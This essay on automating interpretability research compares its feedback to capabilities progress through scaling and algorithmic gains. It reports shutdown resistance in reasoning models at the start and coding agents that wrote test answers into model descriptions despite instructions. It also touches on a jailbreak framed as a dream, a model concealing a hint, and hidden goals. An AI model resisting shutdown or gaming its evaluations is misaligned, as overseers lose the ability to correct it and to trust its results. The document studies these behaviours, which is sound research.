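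Feedback on an explanation rarely comes this quickly or clearly. The researchers' guess about the cause implied that changing the prompt would remove the behaviour, and it did. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* describes a series of increasingly firm instructions, the firmest of which placed shutdown above any other instruction, but clearer instructions only reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models without ending it. Google DeepMind found Palisade's prompts less effective than its own and took this as further evidence that small differences in wording matter a great deal. Palisade's later *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, supports this. Even the position of the instruction mattered, since models obeyed it less in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than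 in the user's message. But sensitivity to wording is a weaker explanation than ambiguity, and an instruction that ranks shutdown above all others hardly seems ambiguous.

A commenter on the investigation had a different worry, that the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their task. Many different goals give an AI system this same reason to stay switched on, and an explicit instruction can override that reasoning in one case without removing it. One of the investigators replied that a model trying only to carry out its instructions would behave the same way, so the case was no longer evidence of a general preference for survival, though it did not rule one out. The commenter answered that reasoning from a particular task to avoiding shutdown was exactly what worried them. The two accepted the data but disagreed about what it implies for more capable models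 in other situations, and running the same environment again would not settle that.

Neither of the Google DeepMind team's examples is strictly mechanistic interpretability. Lindsey's team used a model's internals without explaining much, and the shutdown researchers explained a behaviour but didn't look at internals. The Google DeepMind team says so openly and doesn't much care what people call the work, provided it is useful. The name matters a little for the argument about AI assistants, though, because one could accept that safety research has good feedback on tasks like these and still think that attempts to work out how networks compute have hardly any.

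### Measuring progress towards full understanding

Nanda has told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended that vision in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal opinion published four days after the pragmatic post. He wants researchers to understand networks fully, partly because people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working. He has no watertight definition of full understanding, but he points out that artificial general intelligence is also hard to define, and capabilities researchers have made very rapid progress with imperfect measures.

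One of his measures tests explanations of features. A person or language model sees only the text and the researcher's label for a direction, such as "legal contracts", and guesses how active the direction should be at each word. The researcher then runs the network with these guesses in place of the real activations and measures how much worse it performs. If the direction also responds to the word "shall", the guesses will be wrong there, and the network's predictions will get worse if its later layers rely on that information. The measure therefore penalizes errors in the label according to how much they affect the network's performance.

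The other measure applies to circuits, small sets of components that supposedly produce some behaviour. Researchers switch off everything outside the circuit, for instance by fixing each outside component at its average value, and check whether the behaviour persists. The result depends on which text they average over. Suppose the behaviour is completing sentences about two people. An average over such sentences still carries the information that there are two people, so the components outside the circuit still contribute to the behaviour. An average over all kinds of text mostly removes that contribution. Gao reports that his team's recent circuits pass this stricter version, though in models they trained specially to be easier to interpret. Causal scrubbing is a still harder test, in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever their hypothesis implies that this should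 make no difference.

Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures that Gao and his colleagues can devise. Gao finds this reassuring because it suggests that flaws in the measures aren't yet holding the field back. They would be if methods already did well on every test and researchers still couldn't tell whether they understood anything. Interpretability is nowhere near that point, so for now it can make progress by moving to harder tests. Gao sees the obstacle as social, since a result on a harder test may look no more impressive than an old result on an easier one, and people have little incentive to publish it unless their colleagues value rigour more.

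If every method scores zero on a test, the result shows how far there is to go, but researchers can't use it to tell a slightly better method from a slightly worse one. Gao accepts this and would have researchers use weaker tests in the meantime. This makes interpretability rather less like capabilities research than he suggests, because capabilities researchers can see small improvements in validation loss at almost any level of performance. Nanda's team also doubts that intermediate scores mean much. Perfect reconstruction of a network's activations would be fantastic, but if a new method comes only somewhat closer than the old one, it is unclear what it newly allows anyone to do. The team would judge ambitious work, too, by its results on tasks.

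A commenter on Gao's post questioned the goal of full understanding. If it means that some person can answer any question about the system, nobody could have it, because AI systems take in so much of the world's detail. Giving the person plenty of time for each question doesn't help enough, since to be certain of an answer they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Even good but inconclusive arguments are difficult, because when researchers remove one component, others sometimes compensate, and the damage then understates what the component normally does. The commenter thought that if researchers settled for such arguments, it was unclear why anyone would still call the programme ambitious and not pragmatic. The commenter still liked most of the research Gao describes, and thought much of it more likely than other work to carry over to very different future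 systems. The objection is a good one against full understanding as a goal, but it is weaker against Gao's claim about feedback, because researchers can use a measure to rank methods even if none of them ever reaches the top score.

### When a method passes the test without understanding

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real deception.

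Milder versions have already appeared. When Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the exercise with a secret aim, the researchers looking for that aim had a dataset with a small share of obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. In another project, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found dictionary items that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with them could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Many vectors could do that for uninteresting reasons, but Nanda's team found this result convincing because the search that produced the items had made no reference to refusing to answer. Part of the evidence was therefore how the researchers had found the items, which a score on the task would not record.

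According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, the same pressure could change a whole field. Studying internals takes extra work, yet the resulting methods have to compete with easier ones that ignore internals. If only a better score counts as progress, researchers will drop projects that taught them something about the network but did not improve the score. The easier methods do sometimes win. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and corrected the problem by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody analysed the model's circuits or activations to do this.

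Nanda's team replies that researchers can choose tasks that require understanding. For example, researchers can look for the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving, or build inputs by hand that should fool the model if their account of it is right. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team also tells researchers to try regularly to break their proxies, for instance by testing on a different kind of data, and to replace any proxy that no longer measures progress toward the goal.

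Capabilities researchers get some of this protection easily, from test data that nobody sees until the end. They also extrapolate from small models to large ones, but they can usually check the result by training the larger model. Interpretability researchers can also hold back data, or a second model with a different hidden aim. But they cannot test on the future system that the proxy stands for until it exists, so until then they have to judge whether progress on the task is still progress toward the goal. AI assistants would make that judgement more important, because an agent that can try thousands of methods on a task is likely to find the task's loopholes sooner.

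## The view that new interpretability methods can be found by training and search

The forum post *Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) proposes a way to find new interpretability methods that uses the idea that an agent has more trouble exploiting loopholes in a task it never sees. Its author accepts that the field may need new paradigms, but expects AI systems to be able to find them, provided a computer can check whether each attempt is an improvement. "Interpretability" here covers any method that uses a model's internals and outperforms methods that only observe its behaviour.

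### Rewarding a method for its use on unseen tasks

In this scheme, a research agent writes a candidate method as code. The method processes the target model's weights and activations once and stores a description of the model, such as a set of circuits or a dictionary like a sparse autoencoder's. The research agent isn't told at this stage which tasks the description must help with. An execution agent then attempts a set of held-out tasks about the target model, once with the method and its description and once without them. Training adjusts the research agent according to how much the method helped, and the agent then proposes another method.

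The tasks ask for facts about the target model that anyone could establish by brute force with a great deal of computation, such as how well the model would do on a test with the best possible prompt, or which of many examples would improve it most if it trained on them. Researchers need to compute the brute-force answer only once, however many methods they test. The author guesses that about 25 tasks would be enough, including those the research agent can practise on. A probe trained for one task should get little credit, because it doesn't help with the others. No AI judge may score the answers, because a long search would end up fitting the judge's biases instead of facts about the network.

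For each held-out task t, let Δaₜ be the execution agent's accuracy with the method minus its accuracy without it. Let Δcₜ be the computation it used without the method minus the computation it used with it. The reward for a method m is the average over the n held-out tasks:

R(m) = (1/n) Σₜ Rₜ(Δaₜ, Δcₜ)

The author penalizes computation linearly, so a simple choice is Rₜ = Δaₜ + λΔcₜ, where λ is the number of accuracy points equal in value to one saved unit of computation. The computation used to make the description is not penalized.

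Suppose there are two held-out tasks and two candidate methods. Method A improves accuracy a little and greatly reduces computation, while method B improves accuracy but does not reduce computation. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented example | Accuracy gain (points) | Computation saved (units) | Reward if λ = 0.1 | Reward if λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, best-prompt task | 6 | 60 | 12 | 18 |
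| A, training-example task | −1 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| **A, average** | | | **6.5** | **10.5** |
| B, best-prompt task | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B, training-example task | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **B, average** | | | **7** | **7** |

Method B scores better at the lower value of λ and method A at the higher one, so the choice of λ partly determines which kind of method the research agent learns to produce. The author acknowledges that the scheme may work only if the penalty for computation has exactly the right form, and that finding this form by trial and error could be impractical. Researchers would then need a theory of what makes one description of a network simpler or more efficient than another.

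The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, is looking for such a theory. It wants a general measure that counts both the length of an explanation and whatever the explanation leaves unexplained, so that people could compare very different methods on equal terms. Finding one would be a conceptual breakthrough. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that held-out tasks are more promising because nobody has to define a good explanation first. The tasks only need to reward useful methods and penalise useless ones in practice. If they do, a large part of interpretability would become work in which more computation predictably improves the score, as in much of capabilities research.

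### When agents might manage it, and what they might find

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* bases its forecast on METR's task horizons, which measure how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. It estimates that open-ended interpretability research, including developing new paradigms, requires horizons of 40 to 1,000 hours. It forecasts with 66% confidence that agents could automate this research between 2027 and 2030 if horizons double every 100 to 250 days.

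METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its current tasks measure reliably. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the assumed doubling times give a horizon of 40 hours between the summer of 2026 and early 2027, and 1,000 hours between late 2027 and the spring of 2030. So the measured horizons fit the forecast so far. The assumption that 40 to 1,000 hours is enough for a new paradigm is shakier. The author is very unsure how to convert researchers' working time into horizons. If they could have done parts of the work in parallel, for example, only the longest unbroken stretch should count.

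The author also guesses at which level progress would stall for a year once agents first succeed:

- 5% on full decompilation, which would translate the whole network into terms people use.
- 35% on a substantial partial explanation. Roughly, a model rebuilt from the explanation would perform like a network trained with a tenth of the computation.
- 25% on a collection of useful tools for particular tasks, which give people no systematic insight.
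- 15% on methods that ignore the model's internals and still beat interpretability on every reward that researchers try.
- 20% on something else.

The first two outcomes total 40%, as do the next two. The author therefore thinks that, even if the search succeeds by its own measure, people are about as likely to learn little about how the network works as to learn a lot. In the second outcome, they might need more than a year to absorb what the agents found.

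### Training the explainer itself

Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the AI research organisation Transluce, would skip the search for methods and train an AI assistant to explain models directly. His *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025) is partly a reply to Nanda's team and Gao. He thinks the pragmatic camp gives too little weight to how networks build complex computations from simpler ones, and that the ambitious camp's route is very indirect and may be impossible.

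He would first pick a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internal structure, such as predicting the effect of changing the network's activations. He would then train the assistant on a lot of data and design it so that people can extract what it has learned. More data and computation should make the assistant better at explaining networks without anyone having to think of a better concept. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, and it doesn't much matter whether they are the network's real units, so the dispute over what a feature is would lose most of its practical importance.

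In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), including Steinhardt, built an assistant of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta. The assistant's encoder has learned 32,768 directions in the activations, which the researchers call concepts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it passes on only the 16 most active concepts. The decoder, a lightly modified copy of Llama, receives these concepts and a question about the original model. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to pass on information that would be useful for many questions. A person can trace the decoder's answers to a short list of concepts and look each of them up, since the decoder doesn't have access to the full activations.

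The main stage of training needs no labelled examples. The researchers cut web text into three consecutive 16-token pieces. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses Llama's activations on the second, and the decoder predicts the third. They then keep the encoder fixed and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

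In one test, researchers asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever piece of mathematics. Decoders that read its activations revealed the hint much more often than Llama did. Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving instructions it would normally refuse to give. When the jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, did so less than 30% of the time. Performance on both tests improved with more training data.

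The restriction to 16 concepts makes the answers easy to inspect, but it sometimes made them worse. Removing it more than tripled the recognition rate on the most complicated jailbreak, and the decoder that was best at revealing the secret hint also didn't have the restriction. In both cases the most accurate answers were the hardest for a person to check. The concepts didn't get much easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens of training, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 50 active items overtook them. The autoencoder's dictionary also did better when the researchers planted a known concept in Llama's activations and looked for it among the most active items.

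Huang and colleagues found the same plateau in other methods with similar training objectives, and think that getting past it may take a richer objective or a better architecture. They had already had to fix the training once, when nearly a third of the concepts in one run stopped being active. Two remedies failed before an extra term in the training objective solved the problem. People therefore still had to work out the right objective, even though training found the concepts. A research agent might be able to make that kind of adjustment too, as long as it had a trustworthy score for comparing changes.

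### A search that worked on small models

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for interpretable methods, though on a much easier kind of model. The models predict a number from a row of a table, such as a house's price from its size and age. A coding agent repeatedly rewrites a program that defines a type of model, and receives two scores. The first measures how accurately the resulting models predict across 65 datasets.

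The second score measures whether a language model can understand the fitted models. Each fitted model prints a text description of itself. The language model sees only this text and answers questions about the fitted model, such as what it predicts for a given input or which input would produce a given output. A computer can grade the answers because it can run the fitted model or because the researchers generated the data from a known formula. The agents could use 43 tests during the search, and the researchers held back another 157.

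Users of existing methods must choose between accuracy and readability. TabPFN, the most accurate of the 16 compared, passed 17% of the held-back readability tests. The search produced 467 models, one of which came close to TabPFN in accuracy and passed 71%. The researchers then gave a selection of the new models to four AI data analysts working on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets on which human experts had done reference analyses. The strongest analyst's score rose by 8% and the weakest's by 73%. Pointing the analysts to existing packages of interpretable models made little difference. Repeating the part of the search that used Claude Code would cost about $300, or three months of a $100 monthly subscription.

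The experiment also supports the use of held-back tests. Some of the evolved models scored well on the 43 tests that the agents could see but much worse on the 157 held-back tests. The researchers inspected these models and found that the agents had often written test answers into the printed descriptions, despite instructions not to. Without the held-back tests, these models would have looked like some of the best results.

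A subtler problem is that some of the evolved models print a simplified description but make predictions with a more complicated function. One family, for instance, prints a single slope for each input even where the real relationship bends. A reader can pass many of the tests by understanding the description, and a test detects the mismatch only if the mismatch changes an answer by more than the allowed error.

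Singh and colleagues show that search can cheaply improve interpretability tools when a computer can score them. This was iteration, since the agents mostly combined known algorithms in new ways. The agents could also design a model to be readable, for instance by limiting how many terms it has. Researchers who study a language model instead have to explain a network that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, produced without regard for readability. Success on tabular data is therefore limited evidence that a similar search would work for them.

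### Explanations of things that are not there

An explainer that produces fluent prose can also produce false explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained explainers for several of Anthropic's models. One network describes an activation h in words, and a second network produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from that description alone. The training rewards descriptions that make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so nobody has to supply correct explanations. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

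The descriptions became more informative during training, and some led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for and found faulty training examples in which the prompt was in English but the answer was still in the original language.

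Yet the descriptions also made false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description might name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. The reward may therefore encourage plausible inventions, since a wrong chronicle from the right dynasty still helps the second network roughly reconstruct the activation.

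Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they mostly want to know what the model is thinking, and they have no text to check that against. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* quotes the researchers' own warning that the explainer could make inferences and describe structure that the activation does not contain. It concludes that the method does not provide understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a claim, and that it might also fail as a safety tool.

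That conclusion seems too strong, because researchers can test individual claims by intervening on the model. When a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Researchers can therefore get good hypotheses from an explainer even if its descriptions are poor evidence on their own.

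Activation oracles have similar problems. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced these language models, which are trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in *Building Better Activation Oracles* but found that the oracles still hallucinate frequently. Their largest single gain came from replacing a set of training questions. They suspected that the activations often did not contain the answers to the old questions, so training on them would have taught the oracle to guess.

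An oracle's correct answer can mislead, because the oracle may have reconstructed the surrounding text from the activations and then answered as any reader of that text would. Bauer and colleagues call this shortcut text inversion. It weakens the claim by Huang and colleagues that an assistant which succeeds at a suitable task must have learned something true about the model's internal structure, since the assistant may only have learned to recover the prompt. The new training questions therefore concern the model's later reasoning and are meant to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone.

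An oracle's written confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026). Agreement among repeated answers is a better guide. In a game where the oracle had to name a secret word, it was right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed, precision rose to 94%, but they had to discard about four fifths of the items. Researchers also can't conclude that a concept is absent just because an oracle doesn't mention it, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts.

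The short list of concepts in Huang and colleagues' design offers another check of varying value. They gave Llama 50 harmful requests, which it refused, usually citing the user's safety. The decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability about half the time. In 48 cases, a concept related to legal contexts was among the most active, which the researchers take as independent support. But the label for that concept also covers full stops and references to future events, so it might be active for many reasons. A second case, in which Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and the decoder sometimes reported that it was thinking of dates, is more convincing because earlier work had already shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake.

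### Whether people would learn anything

A commenter on *Prospects for Alignment Automation* agreed that the scheme might automate some kind of research, but doubted that it was interpretability research, because the stored description need not make sense to a person. The author conceded that the result might not be an interpretability method in the current sense, since it only has to be a description that a fixed AI model can use without special training. Singh and colleagues also explicitly aim for tools that AI agents can read, and leave it to future studies to test whether people can read them too.

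People might accept a tool they don't understand if it reliably predicts what a model will do, but they would then have to trust it on cases unlike those it was scored on. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* describes how this could go wrong if a model pursues a hidden goal over a stretch ten times longer than any input in the search. There is no clear reason why the description should represent that goal, since it could score well in the search without doing so. The score would give no warning of this gap, though someone who understood the description might notice it.

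Steinhardt suggests making human understanding part of the reward. An assistant could get a higher reward for claims that people can test, or for answers that help people do better at a task, with a language model standing in for the people to make training practical. But the language model is then an AI judge, and a long search can find answers that it scores highly but that don't help anybody. Tests with real people would be more trustworthy, but an agent could try thousands of methods in the time it takes to run one such test.

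## How much of capabilities progress came from scaling and small improvements

Capabilities researchers can usually tell from a model's loss whether a change worked, so one might expect the field to have advanced by trying many small changes, keeping the ones that helped, and spending more on computation every year. The second premise of the argument about AI assistants is much the same. Researchers have now tested parts of it by returning to old training methods and measuring how much each later change helped.

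They usually measure this as compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same loss as the old one with half the computation, its gain is 2. More exactly, the new method with computation C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with computation C, where f(C) is the gain. The gain is a function of C because it can change with scale. For example, a method's gain can be 2 for small models and 50 for large ones.

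### An estimate from published models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared how well over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts. They fitted a formula in which a model's loss falls with more weights and more training text, and each passing year has the same effect as enlarging both. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023.

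The computation that developers actually used grew about a millionfold over the same years, so scaling contributed more than algorithms did. Ho and colleagues compared earlier and later models and attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms. These results are good support for the part of the premise about scaling.

The 22,000 figure is much less reliable. No two models in the data differ by anything like that factor, and the formula counts better training data as better algorithms. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result. Ho discusses the criticism in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter piece from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He calls the criticism potentially devastating and says the true growth rate might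 be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate. Even a perfect estimate would not show whether the gain came from many small changes or from two big ones.

### What single changes were worth

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports ablation experiments on individual changes, using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (weights), which is tiny by today's standards. In each experiment, the researchers put one old component back into the modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss.

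A newer formula for how each artificial neuron responds to its input gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each word's position in the text gave 1.44. A better optimiser, the rule that turns the network's errors into weight changes, gave 1.67. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps activations within a sensible range earlier in each layer. Three common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%, so a researcher who spends a week comparing them, like the one in the first section, should expect little improvement.

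The combined gain is also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Before the transformer, the standard design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Gundlach and colleagues measured the modern transformer as 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicts 21.7 times. Four of the changes that came after the original transformer together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted by multiplication.

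Gundlach and colleagues compare testing an old component in a modern network to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine may run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing else in the car fits it, and whoever made the swap would then overrate the modern engine. Similarly, a researcher may blame the old component for what is partly a bad fit with the rest of the network. Adding up the improvements claimed in separate papers is therefore likely to give too high a total.

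### Gains that grow with scale

So far the total is below 10, and Ho's estimate was 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from changes whose gain increases with the size of the training run. To check, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve of the same form to each:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−a)

L is the loss, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict text completely. The exponent a measures how quickly extra computation reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

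The small difference in exponents has a large effect. Let ℓ be the target loss minus 1.9. Solving for C gives (A/ℓ)^(1/a), so the ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's is proportional to ℓ^(−4.2), because 1/0.067 − 1/0.093 is about 4.2. If ℓ falls from 3.4 to 2.5, this ratio should grow by a factor of (3.4/2.5)^4.2, or about 3.6. The reported ratio grew from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7. An old-style transformer without the four later changes had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from those changes as roughly constant.

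The other change whose benefit grows with scale is in how developers divide computation between model size and training text. The computation for a training run is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of training text, so a developer with ten times the computation has to choose how much to increase each. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of the increase into a bigger model, with about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. This is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model the team trained to demonstrate it. The two methods perform about equally well for smaller runs, but the difference between them grows for larger ones.

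Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated everything to a typical large training run of 2023.

| Change | Gain | log₁₀ of gain | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360** | **3.53** | **100%** |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Doubling efficiency saves the same proportion of computation whether it comes before or after the other changes, so it should count the same either way. Logarithms turn the product into a sum that can be divided into shares. The two changes whose gains grow with scale contribute 2.55 + 0.57 = 3.12 out of 3.53, or 88%.

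These results suggest a different explanation of the steady progress in Ho's data. If developers invented the transformer once and then trained larger ones every year, each new model would look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of the same size, even though nobody had invented anything since. Gundlach and colleagues work through an example with mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only a few of many subnetworks process each token. They assume that these models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size, so a series of increasingly large ones shows no growth in efficiency against ordinary transformers, but gains 63% a year against LSTMs.

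### How far to trust the 88%

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. Ho called the extrapolation in an earlier version, which went somewhat further, heroic because it covered about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the experimental result at the small end. Few people have worked on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two large changes make up most of the gain in every variant they tried, but the exact figure of 88% depends on these uncertain estimates.

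The share could also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts designs had gains of 7x and 20x that kept growing with computation. If those studies are right, mixture-of-experts belongs with the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, and "everything else" accounts for even less.

The evidence for small improvements is stronger in training data, on which Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Over the whole period, better data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from better recipes. The 2019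 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection started with a scrape of the whole web and trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

Improving training data is almost pure iteration. A researcher tries a different filter, trains a model and checks its score. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could do much of this testing. If data accounts for most of the gain, the premise that progress came from scaling and small improvements is better supported than the ablations suggest.

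The gains may not carry over to the largest models, though. Patel and Han point out that every bad page hurts a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can learn a lot of bad text along with the useful text. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helped less as computation grew, until it was best not to filter. The gains from data and recipes also overlap. Improving both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44.

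Compute-equivalent gain doesn't capture small improvements that make larger training runs workable. Large runs fail in ways that small ones don't. The numbers that guide the weight changes can grow uncontrollably or shrink to almost nothing, or the machines can run out of memory. Patel and Han think the main achievement of work on model design since 2019 was to make larger amounts of computation usable. For example, FlashAttention rearranges the transformer's arithmetic to save time without reducing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1, which counts as no improvement. Gundlach and colleagues also note that some changes with modest gains make training considerably more stable.

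If a training run a thousand times larger would have collapsed without some minor adjustment, that adjustment deserves part of the credit for what the larger run achieved, but no one has worked out how much. Small changes to the algorithm could therefore explain a good deal of the scaling, even though they explain little of the measured efficiency.

### Whether the large changes were new concepts

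If most of the measured efficiency gains came from a few large changes, it matters whether those changes were conceptual. The transformer counts as a conceptual breakthrough because it changed the components researchers build with.

Chinchilla scaling was an unusually valuable iteration, not a conceptual breakthrough. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the existing architecture, measure and question of how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and got a better answer from better experiments. Kaplan and others had introduced the new concept earlier, when they showed that loss falls along a predictable curve as models grow. This gave researchers a new relationship to study, and the concept held up even though some of Kaplan's numbers were wrong. Later researchers traced the errors partly to the small size of the models and to parameters left out of the count.

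The third case came after the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason by giving them problems, letting them write out thousands of steps, grading the final answer, and using the grade to reinforce or discourage the steps that led to it. This method, reinforcement learning, is decades old, and benchmarks in mathematics and programming already existed to show that it worked. But it changed what developers scale up. They now build large numbers of tasks with checkable answers and rely less on predicting ever more text, so on balance it seems fair to call this a new concept too. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the step to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in ordinary training computation would, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

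Reasoning training also depended on timing, because if a model never solves a problem, there is no success to reinforce. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reasoning training began to work partly because the underlying models had become good enough to get some answers right without it. A careful researcher who tried it on 2019 models might have correctly reported that it failed.

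Ilya Sutskever worked on several of the best-known systems in the field. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from his time at OpenAI, he says that deep learning began with neural networks and a training procedure that already existed, and that the "giant conceptual breakthrough" was realizing how much a big network trained this way could do. He also says that he spends a modest part of his work inventing wholly new ideas, and most of his time understanding results and deciding what to run next. Superposition in interpretability was similarly an old idea, taken from neuroscience, that researchers came to understand in a new way.

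So capabilities research has depended on new concepts as well, but unlike interpretability it had agreed scores to recognise them by.

Researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion from a score. They long believed that transformers train far worse with plain gradient descent than with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap. In a second interview by Patel, from November 2025 and also titled *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever says that an unnoticed bug can make an experiment contradict a correct idea. A researcher then has to decide whether to keep debugging or give up. The loss curve can't settle this, and Sutskever relies on research taste, a strong prior sense of how things ought to work.

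More computation may be able to replace some conceptual insight. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a very badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much, at the scale of computing available then, that its discoverer could hardly miss it. Sutskever made a similar guess about the past. Asked what would have happened if he and the other pioneers had never been born, he said that deep learning might have arrived about a year later, since computers kept getting faster and would have made it easy to stumble on. He stressed that nobody can rerun history to check.

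### What Sutton's lesson supports

People who think scale explains nearly all capabilities progress often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually prove most effective, by a large margin. In his account, researchers keep trying to build their knowledge of a subject into their systems. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a cruder method with far more computation eventually overtakes them.

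In 1997, a chess computer that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes with networks that learn their own.

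Sutton's cases support the claim about scaling but not the one about small improvements. He credits two kinds of method, search and learning, and says that somebody first had to find a way to use the extra computation. Gundlach and colleagues' curves show that developers would have gained much less from the whole millionfold increase if they had used it on LSTMs. Researchers also kept some human ideas. Sutton notes that vision networks kept convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image and so builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears.

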